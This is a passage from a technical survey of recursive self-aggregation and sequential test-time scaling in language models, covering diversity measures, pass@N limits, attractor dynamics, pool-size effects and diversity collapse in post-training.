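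$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\bigr)$$

The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number of kinds. It starts from an N × N table of similarities between candidates, with ones on the diagonal, and divides every entry by N. If λ₁, …, λ_N are the eigenvalues of the result, the score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

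A pool of identical candidates scores 1, and a pool of N candidates with nothing in common scores N. If the pool contains a few kinds of candidate, identical within each kind and unrelated across kinds, each non-zero eigenvalue is the fraction of the pool that one kind makes up.

The table compares the measures on a pool of 16 answers of at most two kinds. The distance between two answers is 0 if they are the same kind and 1 if they are not.

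| Split of the pool | Distinct answers | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 2 | 0.53 | 2.00 |
| 11 and 5 | 2 | 0.46 | 1.86 |
| 15 and 1 | 2 | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| 16 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The number of distinct answers changes only once the minority has disappeared, while the other two measures fall as it shrinks. But those two measures are only as reliable as the similarities used to compute them, and real embeddings give similarities that are much less clear-cut than zeros and ones.

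### Wording and strategy

An embedding reflects how a solution is written as well as how it works. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested how much this matters in mathematics. They collected 80 pairs of correct solutions and asked annotators with engineering-related degrees whether each pair took the same approach. Approaches counted as different if they used different mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), set the problem up differently, or took a different viewpoint (such as coordinates instead of classical geometry). Each pair had two annotators, who agreed 80% of the time, so the distinction is usable but not always clear.

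Cosine distance between embeddings often disagreed with the human labels. Solutions with different approaches could be close together, partly because correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text. They restate the same conditions and format the answer the same way. The median word overlap was 61%, and the distances separated approaches less well on problems with more overlap. Rewording could also move solutions with the same approach far apart. When Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the method, for instance turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, two solutions with the same approach ended up farther apart than original solutions with different approaches.

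They then had a language model sort larger sets of solutions by approach, after checking that it matched the human labels 85% of the time. Five existing diversity measures, including embedding distance, could usually distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. A curve of embedding distance can therefore show a pool shrinking to a single approach, but it may well not show the earlier losses of approaches.

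Surface diversity can rise even as the number of strategies falls. Lee and colleagues examined a training method that rewards varied text. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 before training to 1.52 after it. The text became more varied later in training, but about 81% of that gain came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach. Although this result comes from training rather than aggregation, it is a good reason to be cautious about any rise in an embedding curve.

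### Diversity and pass@N in RSA

Venkatraman and colleagues tracked diversity in RSA on AIME-25, measuring it as the average cosine distance between ModernBERT embeddings of the candidates. Diversity jumped after the first aggregation and then declined steadily. In pools of 16, it was lower after ten steps with groups of four than with groups of two. With groups of four, it ended lowest in a pool of 4 and highest in a pool of 16, but pool size made less difference than group size.

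Random copying can't produce the jump, because copies never add variety. The change of prompt may be one cause. All the candidates in the first pool answer the same prompt, but each later candidate is generated from its own group of earlier solutions and may pick up their wording. New combinations of steps could also raise the distance. The measure, which Venkatraman and colleagues call imperfect, can't distinguish between these two explanations.

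The later decline doesn't look like pure drift either. Under random copying, group size would have no effect and pool size would have a large one. After nine rounds, the chance that two candidates differ would average 56% of its starting value in a pool of 16 and 8% in a pool of 4. The measured pattern is nearly the reverse. Most of the narrowing on AIME-25 therefore probably comes from what the aggregator does with a group, such as blending its members or favouring what they share. Persistent differences in wording could also hide part of the effect of pool size.

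Pass@N stayed roughly level on AIME-25 and HMMT-25 but fell by 6–8% on LiveCodeBench. The gap between pass@N and pass@1 shrank on all three, and faster in smaller pools. Venkatraman and colleagues use this gap to predict how much a set of candidates can gain from aggregation.

A closing gap isn't necessarily good news. For one question with c correct candidates in a pool of N, the gap is

$$\text{pass@}N - \text{pass@}1 = \begin{cases} 1 - c/N & \text{if } c \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

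The gap between pass@1 and pass@N shrinks when correct candidates take over the pool, but it also disappears when no correct candidates remain. If all the candidates agree, there is no gap, whether they are right or wrong. On LiveCodeBench, pass@1 rose by about 7 points in the main experiment. If the 6–8% fall in pass@N is also in percentage points, it accounts for roughly half of the convergence.

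The flat pass@N curves on mathematics are weaker evidence than they look. On a 30-problem benchmark, a 7-point fall is only two problems. Pass@N can also stay flat if the pool loses every correct answer to one problem but gains one for another. The LiveCodeBench set has 1,055 problems, so a fall of 6–8 points there means that the number of problems with at least one working program in the pool fell by 63 to 84.

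### Choosing the pool size, group size and number of rounds

Venkatraman and colleagues conclude from these curves that a larger pool raises the accuracy a run could eventually reach but slows the spread of good reasoning, while larger groups speed it up. More rounds almost always help, although accuracy on Reasoning Gym's cognition and ARC puzzles declined after about five.

The best pool size, group size and number of rounds therefore depend on one another. If there is time for many rounds, a large pool works even with small groups. If time is short and the prompt can't hold more solutions, they recommend a smaller pool, because a large pool that hasn't mixed is less useful than a small one that has. In their tests, which used ten steps and groups of four, enlarging the pool helped at first on every task, but the largest pools did slightly worse on AIME-25 and the games.

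If each copy of a lone correct candidate has about 2.5 successors per round, the copies take at least three rounds to fill a pool of 16 and more than five to fill a pool of 128. The real figures would be higher, since growth slows as copies start to share groups.

All of this advice is for getting a high pass@1. Someone who plans to run a test suite on the final pool cares more about pass@N, which on LiveCodeBench was higher at the start than at the end, so ten rounds may be too many for them.

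### Falling pass@N on code and science questions

In *V1*, another group (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same decline on code. They ran RSA on LiveCodeBench with GPT-OSS-20B and with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model used in most of the original RSA experiments, and kept the original pool size, group size and number of steps. Pass@N fell steadily over the steps for both models. They conclude that RSA often discards or damages correct solutions that differ from the rest. Their main argument for judging the original candidates instead of rewriting them is that pass@1 after aggregation rarely exceeds the pass@N of the first samples.

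The two sets of curves aren't directly comparable because Singh and colleagues sampled programs at a temperature of 0.6, while the original experiments used 1.0. A lower temperature keeps a model's output closer to its most likely text, so their pools probably began with less variety. The decline still appears in both studies and in two quite different models, so it is unlikely to be specific to one set-up.

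Maheswaran and colleagues plotted diversity and pass@K, where K is the pool size, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. When they used a single model, diversity fell after the early rounds and pass@K fell with it. Both curves were higher and flatter in runs that mixed models. They argue that without an external check, the loop can only amplify reasoning that the model can already recognise and reproduce, and that diversity is necessary to keep pass@K up.

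The link is plausible, but these curves are weak evidence of cause. Two quantities that both decline over ten rounds will correlate even if neither affects the other. The comparison with mixed models doesn't establish cause either, because a second model adds new abilities as well as variety. On multiple-choice questions, pass@K also depends partly on how many of the options the pool still contains, so it will tend to fall with diversity even if the pool loses only lucky guesses. If 16 candidates guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 99% of the time.

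The AIME-25 results also show that diversity can fall without hurting pass@N. Some narrowing is expected when recombination succeeds, since a pool of 16 correct answers to an AIME problem contains only one distinct answer. Narrowing is a problem if it removes correct answers rather than wrong ones, but no diversity measure can distinguish the two cases.

Lee and colleagues come closer to a causal test. They prompted models to follow particular solution plans, then built candidate sets of equal size that covered different numbers of plans. The sets had the same expected accuracy per candidate, but those covering more plans had higher pass@k and gave better results with voting and best-of-N selection. This held for three small models. Varied strategies therefore help in a fixed pool, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the decline over RSA's rounds comes from losing that variety.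 In a further experiment, training a model to seek several approaches helped mainly on problems where it could carry out the alternatives.

One likely reason code suffers more than mathematics is that correct programs don't visibly agree. Two correct solutions to an AIME problem end in the same number, which an aggregator can detect. Two correct programs may have little text in common, so a group with two of them looks much like a group with none. A rewrite can also introduce a bug that makes a program fail one hidden test, whereas a slightly garbled derivation often still ends in the right number. Nobody has yet separated these explanations, and the small size of the mathematics benchmarks may account for part of the difference.

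### Attractors

Pass@N and diversity describe a pool at one moment. They don't show whether the procedure could still go somewhere else. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, address this by treating repeated answering as a system that moves from state to state. A state is whatever the method carries forward: a single answer in self-refinement, the whole pool in RSA. A set of states A is an attractor if it meets three conditions:

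1. From any state in A, the chance that the next state lies outside A is less than ε₀.
2. A larger set of states contains A, and from anywhere in that set the system is inside A some number of steps later with probability above 1 − ε₁.
3. No smaller set within A is itself an attractor.

Rance and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.1. An attractor is then a set that the system has at least a 90% chance of staying in at each step, and that also draws in runs from outside.

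Long answers never repeat word for word, so the researchers grouped them before looking for attractors. For each question, they took the answers from three runs of the same method and model. GPT-OSS-20B summarised every answer in four sentences, an embedding model turned the summaries into vectors, and a standard clustering algorithm grouped nearby vectors, with about 12 answers per cluster. The researchers then counted how often an answer in one cluster led to an answer in another. These frequencies define a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. They searched sets of clusters and found those that meet the definition of an attractor. Using summaries removes much of the variation in wording but may also obscure small differences in strategy.

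RSA needed an extra step, because whole pools are too large to compare directly. The pools had 12 candidates and the groups three. Rance and colleagues found attractors among individual answers, then counted a pool as caught when at least six of its 12 candidates belonged to the same one. They chose the threshold for individual answers so that a candidate lands in the attractor at least 70.15% of the time if its group contains any member. From a pool with six members, the chance that a new candidate lands there is at least

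$$0.7015 \times \left(1 - \frac{6}{12}\cdot\frac{5}{11}\cdot\frac{4}{10}\right) \approx 0.638$$

With 12 such draws, at least six land in the attractor about 90% of the time, as the definition requires. The calculation assumes that the rest of the group has little effect. A direct check supports it. When the researchers generated new next states from states already in attractors, 92–100% stayed there, depending on the method, model and benchmark.

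The experiment tested three methods with three models (GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B) on three benchmarks, making 27 combinations. Two benchmarks were olympiad-style mathematics and one was puzzle games. In one of the methods, reasoning cache, the model summarises its last answer and then answers again from the summary. On average, 53.8% of runs were in an attractor by the fourth state. The table averages the nine combinations for each method.

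| Method | Caught by the fourth state, range | Caught, average | Pairs of runs where only one attractor is all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning cache | 23.3–73.2% | 43.7% | 19.1% |
| Self-refinement | 27.0–71.4% | 45.1% | 17.4% |
| RSA | 60.7–88.7% | 72.6% | 9.7% |

RSA's rate is high partly because it writes more answers per state. By the fourth state, it has written 48 answers and the other methods only four. Rance and colleagues also suggest that having more answers in each state gives RSA more chances to find an attractor. Since an RSA pool counts as caught when half of it belongs to an attractor, a pool caught in a wrong attractor may still contain a correct candidate.

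Many attractors are harmless. In one example, the task is to find the smallest n such that, in every convex polygon with 1,001 sides, any n diagonals are together at least as long as the remaining ones. In one run of self-refinement, the model's first answer was 499,000, which is correct, and it kept repeating that answer, so the run was in an attractor from the start. In another run, the model made a different elementary mistake in each of its first three answers. From the fourth answer on, it kept giving a long, false argument that a regular polygon must be the worst case.

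To estimate how many attractors are both wrong and avoidable, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs with the same method, model and question. Among pairs where both runs ended in attractors, 15.4% had one attractor with only wrong answers and one with at least some correct answers. In each such pair, the model could have avoided the wrong attractor, since the other run found something better. So at least 7.7% of attractors (half of 15.4%) are both wrong and avoidable. Because 74.7% of runs ended in attractors, the researchers estimate that escaping the avoidable ones could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points. For RSA alone, the same halving gives just under 5% of attractors.

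The 7.7% is a lower bound because the method undercounts avoidable traps on questions where nearly every run fails. If runs on a question end in a wrong attractor 90% of the time, two runs differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the method counts only 9% of the attractors as avoidable traps. The 5.8-point gain is less certain, because a run would have to leave the wrong attractor, reach the better one and then return a correct answer from it. A method that helps runs escape wrong attractors may also make them leave right ones.

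Coverage nearly stopped growing once runs entered an attractor. This is consistent with attractors trapping runs, but coverage counts each question only once, so a run that has already solved its question can't add to it. Rance and colleagues observed a large jump in coverage just before runs entered an attractor, probably because correct answers often form attractors themselves.

The effect was much weaker on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of abstract grid puzzles, where only 22–26% of RSA runs were caught in an attractor by the fourth state. The reason is unclear, but high attractor rates may be typical of the three main benchmarks rather than of reasoning tasks in general.

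### When a larger pool does worse

Buvanesh and colleagues found that raising the pool size from 8 to 128 lowered RSA's final accuracy by 6 percentage points with GPT-OSS-20B on 131 LiveCodeBench problems, despite using about 16 times as much computation. This suggests that chance is not the main threat, since larger pools are less likely to lose answers by chance. In a pool of 16, random copying often loses an answer held by one candidate in a single round. The same share of a pool of 128 is eight candidates, which almost never all disappear at once.

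Slow mixing could explain a small loss like the one Venkatraman and colleagues saw, in which case more rounds would repair it. This is less convincing here because Buvanesh and colleagues also compared pool sizes after running the method until accuracy levelled off, and larger pools still did worse.

On one problem, number 120, part of the trouble came from replies in which the model tried to call a tool to test its code. The benchmark asks for a complete Python program in one reply, and the grading software provides no tools, so these replies always fail. In pools of 128, they rose from 5.8% of the first pool to 40% of the last, even though the prompt kept asking for a program. They stayed rare in pools of 8.

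Random copying would have left the average share at 5.8%, so the aggregator must have favoured the faulty format. The bias needn't be strong, because going from 5.8% to 40% over nine rounds multiplies the odds by about 11, which requires the odds to rise by roughly 30% per round. The model may be imitating the form of the replies it is given.

Adding this bias to the copying model explains why pool size matters. A standard approximation in population genetics gives the chance that a favoured variant with x copies eventually takes over a pool of N:

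$$u = \frac{1 - e^{-2sx}}{1 - e^{-2sN}}$$

Here s, the growth in log-odds per round, is about 0.26. Suppose each candidate in the first pool has a 5.8% chance of being faulty and the fault never arises anew in later rounds. Then 62% of pools of 8 start with no faulty reply, and when a pool starts with just one, the fault often dies out by chance. Averaged over possible first pools, the fault eventually takes over about 18% of pools of 8 but 95% of pools of 128, because a large pool nearly always starts with enough faulty replies for the fault to survive the early rounds.

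A larger pool makes rare answers, whether correct or wrong, less likely to disappear by chance, so the result depends more on how the aggregator selects answers. If it can pick out good minority answers, a larger pool gives it more of them to keep. If it favours the majority, a correct answer that makes up a third of a small pool may still win after a lucky round or two, but one that makes up a third of a large pool almost certainly won't.

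We don't know how much of the 6-point loss comes from this mechanism. One problem out of 131 can account for at most 0.8 points, so similar faults would have to spread on at least seven other problems to explain the rest.

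## Whether the first pool sets the limit

Papers on repeated aggregation often treat pass@N as the limit on what a run can achieve, but some compute it on the current round's pool and others on the starting pool. A fairer comparison may be a much larger set of independent samples, generated with as much compute as the whole run. These figures can differ widely, and not all of them are strict upper bounds.

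### Three different limits

No selector can score higher than the pass@N of the pool it picks from, and by the same arithmetic, pass@1 can't exceed pass@N in any round. Venkatraman and colleagues found experimentally that pass@1 climbed towards pass@N, but the bound would hold for any procedure, including one that made the answers worse.

Selecting answers from the first pool can't give accuracy above that pool's pass@N. The same limit applies to an aggregator only if the model never writes a correct answer after reading only wrong ones (g(0) = 0 in the earlier notation), because a question whose first pool is all wrong then stays wrong in every later round. After one round the limit is lower, at pass@K, since a new candidate can be correct only if its own group of K answers contained a correct one. The limit rises with further rounds because a candidate can draw on more of the original answers,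 up to K² after two rounds. If g(0) is above zero, the aggregator's accuracy may exceed any of these limits.

RSA can also be compared with independent sampling that uses the same number of model calls. With 16 candidates over ten generations, RSA makes 160 calls, 16 to fill the first pool and 144 to aggregate. Those calls could instead produce 160 independent samples, from which a perfect selector would reach pass@160. No theorem puts RSA above or below pass@160, but RSA would have to exceed it to show that aggregation reaches answers that plain sampling would miss.

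If a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, a first pool of 16 answers contains a correct one in 28% of runs, while 160 independent samples contain one 96% of the time. A run that starts with only wrong candidates and finds the right answer in round six has improved on its first pool, but the same number of independent samples would nearly always have included a correct answer too.

However, the same number of calls can take different amounts of compute. Farmanfarmaian's model wrote about a fifth as much after reading four wrong solutions as when it started from scratch. At that ratio, a 160-call run would write about as much text as 46 fresh attempts, although it would also read four solutions in each aggregation call. Pass@160 is therefore a strict standard, perhaps too strict where reading takes little compute.

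### Evidence for the first pool as a limit

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, researchers from Meta and two universities ran several rounds of aggregation with the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-4B. For both models, pass@1 never rose above the first round's pass@4. The researchers conclude that pass@k is an upper bound on self-aggregation, and that the model cannot build correct solutions from incorrect ones.

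The curves don't establish that the model is unable to solve questions whose first pool was all wrong. Suppose that 80 of 100 first pools contain a correct answer, and that the run answers 72 of those 80 questions correctly and loses the other 8. Suppose it also solves 5 of the 20 questions whose first pool was all wrong. Final accuracy is 77%, below the 80% limit, even though the model solved a quarter of the questions that started with no correct answer. Staying under the first pool's pass@N shows only that the run didn't gain more questions than it lost.

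Singh and colleagues base their case for selection on the same regularity, since a selector that came close to the first pool's pass@N would do about as well as aggregation, without discarding anything. Such a selector is hard to find. Venkatraman and colleagues had their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model judge 160 of its own candidates, and averaged the accuracy of the ones it accepted. Selection could have scored as high as pass@160, but the accepted candidates averaged 48.2% on AIME-25 and 50.9% on LiveCodeBench, only 4.3 and 1.3 points above a single sample. RSA reached 73.2% and 56.7%.

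Selection and aggregation aren't exclusive, either. Singh and colleagues suggest that a better judge could also choose which candidates to aggregate.

### Runs that beat the first round's pass@4

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* also contains runs that break the pattern. The researchers started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model without the usual further training, and trained it in several ways with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They then ran three rounds of aggregation. The table gives percentages averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

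| Training | First-round pass@1 | First-round pass@4 | Pass@1 after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| On solving problems directly | 24.9 | 33.6 | 28.1 |
| On aggregating stored answers | 19.7 | 27.4 | 31.5 |

At least in this comparison, the aggregator's skill mattered more than the quality of the first pool. Training on direct solutions gave a first-round pass@4 about 6 points higher than aggregation training did, but it finished about 3 points lower. The untrained model got worse every round despite a pass@4 of nearly 26%.

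The model with aggregation training finished above its own first-round pass@4 on all four benchmarks. It may still have stayed within the first pool's limit, because the researchers generated 32 solutions per problem. If the later rounds drew on all of them, the limit was pass@32, which was presumably higher. The result on HMMT 2025 is harder to explain this way. Accuracy there reached 12.1% after a single round, against a pass@4 of 9.0%, a difference of only about one problem in 30. If the groups held four solutions each, some of the correct answers would have to come from groups with no correct solution, but larger groups could also explain the result.

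More direct evidence that aggregators can in principle beat the first pool comes from Farmanfarmaian's model, which sometimes recovered a correct answer from a group of answers that were all wrong. But in 36 tries it never did so on problems where 24 independent samples were all wrong, so it succeeded only on problems where more sampling would also have found the correct answer.

Those 36 failures don't rule out success in a full run. If aggregation had a 2% chance of success on such questions, 36 independent attempts would all fail about half the time. At the same rate, about 95% of runs with 144 aggregation calls would produce at least one correct answer. Rare successes could therefore matter over ten rounds if later rounds kept the correct answers.

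The divisor-sum example from the RSA paper is weaker evidence than it first appears. Venkatraman and colleagues count the table in the aggregated solution as new information, but it covers the same divisors as the fourth candidate. That candidate left out the factor 7 and then corrected the mistake, while the aggregated solution went straight to the right products. The model wrote a new step, but the step was a tidier way to reach a result already in the group, and a selector that picked the fourth candidate would probably have done as well.

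### Sequential attempts against independent samples

Rance and colleagues compared coverage at 60 answers per question. Self-refinement and reasoning cache produced 60 answers one after another, while RSA produced five generations of 12. For the parallel baseline, they generated 180 independent answers and averaged coverage over random sets of 60. The table shows coverage in percent when GPT-OSS-120B wrote every answer.

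| Method | IMO-AnswerBench (400 questions) | AMO-Bench-P (39) | Reasoning Gym games (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 82.8 | 64.5 | 79.0 |
| Reasoning cache | 81.3 | 64.1 | 77.0 |
| Self-refinement | 84.3 | 62.4 | 80.7 |
| RSA | 80.0 | 66.7 | 79.0 |

With one model, the sequential methods beat the parallel baseline in three of the nine comparisons, did worse in five and tied in one. Every difference is under 3 points, and RSA's lead on AMO-Bench-P is less than one question. The sequential methods had a consistent advantage only when the researchers mixed models. The single-model comparisons also slightly favour self-refinement and reasoning cache, because they count only answers and not the critique or summary that these methods write before each new one.

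Only the 12 answers in RSA's first pool, out of 60 in total, were independent. If RSA's coverage was still close to the parallel baseline's, later rounds must have solved questions that the first pool missed, unless pass@12 was already about as high. Coverage includes correct answers that the run later dropped, so it can be well above final accuracy.

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found a clearer disadvantage for sequential sampling. They tested Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and programming. Each model wrote chains of up to eight answers, seeing either only its previous answer or all its earlier ones. Choosing among independent samples, by vote or with tests, gave better results than taking the last answer in the chain.

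Selection didn't explain the gap. On AIME 2025, Gu and colleagues gave both methods an ideal selector, which always finds a correct answer if there is one, and the gap remained or, in some cases, grew. An ideal selector's accuracy is the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, so dependent attempts produced a correct answer on fewer questions than the same number of independent ones.

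Long prompts didn't explain it either. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of programming questions without extra text and 63.2% with about 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of them. This also makes prompt length a less likely reason for the poor results Farmanfarmaian saw when he showed a model solutions to unrelated problems. But his model was much smaller, and models may imitate finished solutions more than stray code.

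Gu and colleagues instead blame a lack of exploration. When the prompt included all earlier answers, the models' reasoning eventually shrank to under 2,000 tokens on average, and their answers became more alike. On one AIME problem with the answer 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 in both its seventh and eighth attempts, using the same false shortcut in nearly the same words. Even error messages didn't always prevent repetition. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts at one problem, although it kept failing the same public test. RSA may have less of this problem because the answers in its first pool are generated independently and each call uses a different group of answers.

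Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, report a more favourable result for a single chain of refinements. They show the model its last solution in full, describe it neutrally as a previous attempt, and ask for an independent solution. On AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, ten refinements raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 53.8% to 63.6%. Using a similar total number of tokens, the chain beat majority voting by 2.1 points.

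The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Gu and colleagues matched the number of answers, while Wu and colleagues matched tokens, which helps a chain because its later answers tend to be shorter. Beating a vote is also easier than beating pass@N. In one example, the task is to find the expected length of one end piece of a stick that is broken repeatedly. Of 11 independent answers, three were 1/10, which is wrong, and only two were the correct 63/256, so the vote failed. The chain found the correct answer on its eleventh attempt, but a perfect selector would also have found it among the independent answers.

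Wu and colleagues also give a simple model in which the starting point sets no limit at all. Let f be the chance that a refinement fixes a wrong answer and b the chance that it breaks a correct one. If both stay constant, accuracy a changes from one attempt to the next as

$$a_{k+1} = (1-b)\,a_k + f\,(1-a_k)$$

and tends to f/(f + b), whatever the accuracy of the first attempt. The measured rates were 3.84% for fixes and 1.96% for breaks, with an average predicted limit of 65.4%.

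However, accuracy improved faster than it would have at constant rates. At these values, the distance to the limit would shrink by only 5.8% per refinement, leaving accuracy at about 59% after ten refinements instead of the 63.6% observed. The rates come from a separate batch, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that most fixes happened early, on questions the model could already solve some of the time. On a question where f is close to zero, a wrong first answer still leads to a wrong final answer.

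### When a fall in pass@N costs accuracy

Convergence on the right answer can't lower pass@N, because a question counts in full whether one candidate out of 16 is correct or all 16 are. When a benchmark's pass@N falls, more pools have lost their last correct candidate than have gained their first. Pass@1 can rise at the same time, because other pools are converging on correct answers.

Losing a correct answer lowers final accuracy only if the last selection step could have chosen it. With a test suite that never errs, accuracy falls by as much as pass@N does. With a random pick, losing the only correct candidate out of 16 lowers the chance of success on that question by about 6 percentage points, while going from 8 correct candidates to 16 raises it by 50. With a majority vote, losing a correct answer that wasn't the most common one doesn't affect accuracy.

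Most selectors fall somewhere between a random pick and a perfect choice. Let r be the share of the gap between pass@1 and pass@N that a selector closes, and suppose that r is the same before and after aggregation. If the run raises pass@1 by u points and lowers pass@N by d points, accuracy after selection changes by

$$u - r\,(u + d)$$

so aggregation helps only when r is below u/(u + d). On LiveCodeBench, RSA raised pass@1 by about 7 points and lowered pass@N by 6–8%. If those are percentage points, the break-even value is about one half. A selector that closes more than half the gap would do better on the first pool, at a tenth of the generation calls. The log-probability rule for Codex, which closed about a sixth of its gap, would do better after aggregation. On AIME-25, where pass@N stayed roughly level, d is close to zero, so aggregation should help almost any selector that isn't already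 nearly perfect.

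## Starting from a better and more varied pool

A selector and an aggregator can both do better when the first pool contains correct answers to more questions. The pool can improve in quality, with a larger share of correct candidates, or in variety, with candidates that take a wider range of approaches. Higher quality raises pass@1 and usually pass@N, while more variety can raise pass@N without raising pass@1.

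### Why the first pool may already be narrow

A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text. It then goes through post-training, which usually has up to three stages: supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference training, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning. Each stage can concentrate the model's probability on fewer kinds of answer.

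In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the diversity of answers from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks including mathematics, code, summaries and stories. The average Vendi score, the effective number of kinds of answer, fell from about 3.4 in the base model, before post-training, to about 1.8 in the finished models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell to about 1.3. If 16 answers were of two unrelated kinds, a score of 1.8 would mean a split of about 12 to 4, and a score of 1.3 would mean about 15 to 1.

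The table shows where the loss happened, as a percentage of the base model's average embedding distance.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | n/a | n/a | −7 | 93 |

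The Think model lost most of its diversity while imitating about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models. The Instruct model started from that narrowed checkpoint, and fine-tuning it on answers from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Preference training then removed much of what had been recovered. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data affects when diversity disappears, but perhaps not how much remains at the end. Turning off the Think model's reasoning at answer time didn't restore its diversity.

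Filling the first pool from a less trained model gives it fewer correct answers. The RL-Zero versions kept most of their diversity but solved only 50–61% of GSM8K in one attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

Some of the narrowing also comes just from removing wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57–64% of the fall in diversity remained on mathematics, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Low diversity on GSM8K did little harm to pass@16, which was 94–97% for every version. The harm is clearer on HumanEval, where Think beat Instruct on a single attempt (87.7% to 81.2%) but had a lower pass@16 (95.7% to 98.2%). The diversity scores cover only the final response, not the reasoning before it, so similar answers may still come from different lines of thought.

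In the workshop paper *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found the trade-off in accuracy itself. As supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1, pass@k fell quickly, and neither reinforcement learning nor self-improvement restored it. They attribute the early fall to the model converging on one reasoning path and one final answer per question. They also estimated the best pass@k an oracle could reach with access to the model's full distribution over final answers. Temperature and similar sampling settings fell well short of it, which suggests that better sampling could recover some of the variety without retraining. As a remedy, they propose interpolating between the weights of different models.

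### A stronger first pool

Maheswaran and colleagues tested whether a strong model is more useful at the start of a run or in the later rounds. They paired a stronger and a weaker model, let one write the first pool and the other do all the recombining, and then swapped the roles. The table gives accuracy after nine rounds, averaged over four runs.

| Stronger and weaker model | Benchmark | Stronger model starts | Weaker model starts |
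|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B | HMMT 2025 | 89% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 88% | 65% |

The difference is about one problem out of 30 on HMMT but about seven on AIME. Maheswaran and colleagues conclude that final accuracy depends mostly on the quality of the first pool, and they use the strongest model to write it.

This tests the first pool's strength, not its diversity. In each run a single model wrote all the first candidates, and the stronger model's pool may well have been less varied. Final accuracy also doesn't show how much recombination added. The Thinking model may have solved most of the AIME problems before the Instruct model started recombining answers, in which case the Instruct model only had to keep the correct ones.

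The 65% is surprisingly low, given that Venkatraman and colleagues reached 73.2% on AIME 2025 with the Instruct model in both roles. A stronger aggregator doesn't seem to have helped a weak first pool here, although other settings may have differed. In the training results in the previous section, a better aggregator did make up for a worse first pool, but those runs started from a base model that made its answers worse when it recombined them. The first pool is more likely to determine the result once both models can recombine competently, as these probably can.

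### Raising the temperature

Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest way to add variety. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* varied the temperature of the first pool and kept it at 1.0 for aggregation. The figures are averages for Qwen3-4B-Thinking over three competitions (HMMT, AIME and BRUMO, a contest held at Brown University).

| Starting temperature | First-round pass@1 | First-round pass@k | Pass@1 after aggregation |
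|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| 0.8 | 65.8 | 81.3 | 74.9 |
| 1.0 | 65.7 | 81.7 | 75.2 |

This comparison best isolates the effect of variety, because pass@1 barely changes while pass@k and the final result both rise. But the effects are small. The final gain of 1.1 points is one problem out of about 90, and it is larger than the 0.7-point rise in pass@k. Either some of the gain is noise, or varied candidates also help on questions where the pool already had a correct answer.

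Raising the temperature helps only up to a point. In a separate experiment in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model four attempts at each of 1,833 hard programming problems. It solved 42 at a temperature of 0.85, 64 at 1.5 and only 34 at 2.5, where the text began to break down.

### Training for pass@k

Reinforcement learning normally rewards each correct answer separately, which encourages a model to repeat whatever works most often. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* introduces a method called ParaGator that instead rewards the first answers as a set. Suppose the model writes n candidates for a training problem and W of them are wrong. The training signal for each candidate is then

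$$A_{\text{correct}} = 1-\mu, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = 1-\mu-\frac{\binom{W-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}$$

where μ is the estimated pass@k for the problem. The fraction is the chance that k − 1 other candidates, drawn at random, are all wrong as well. A positive signal makes similar answers more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

With n = 8, k = 4 and one correct candidate, the correct one gets +0.5 and each wrong one gets about −0.07. With five correct candidates, any set of four must include a correct one, so all the signals are zero. Training for pass@k therefore stops changing the model on a problem once enough of its answers are correct. Rewarding answers separately would still give +0.375 to each correct candidate and −0.625 to each wrong one, which would keep pushing the model towards the solution it already produces most often.

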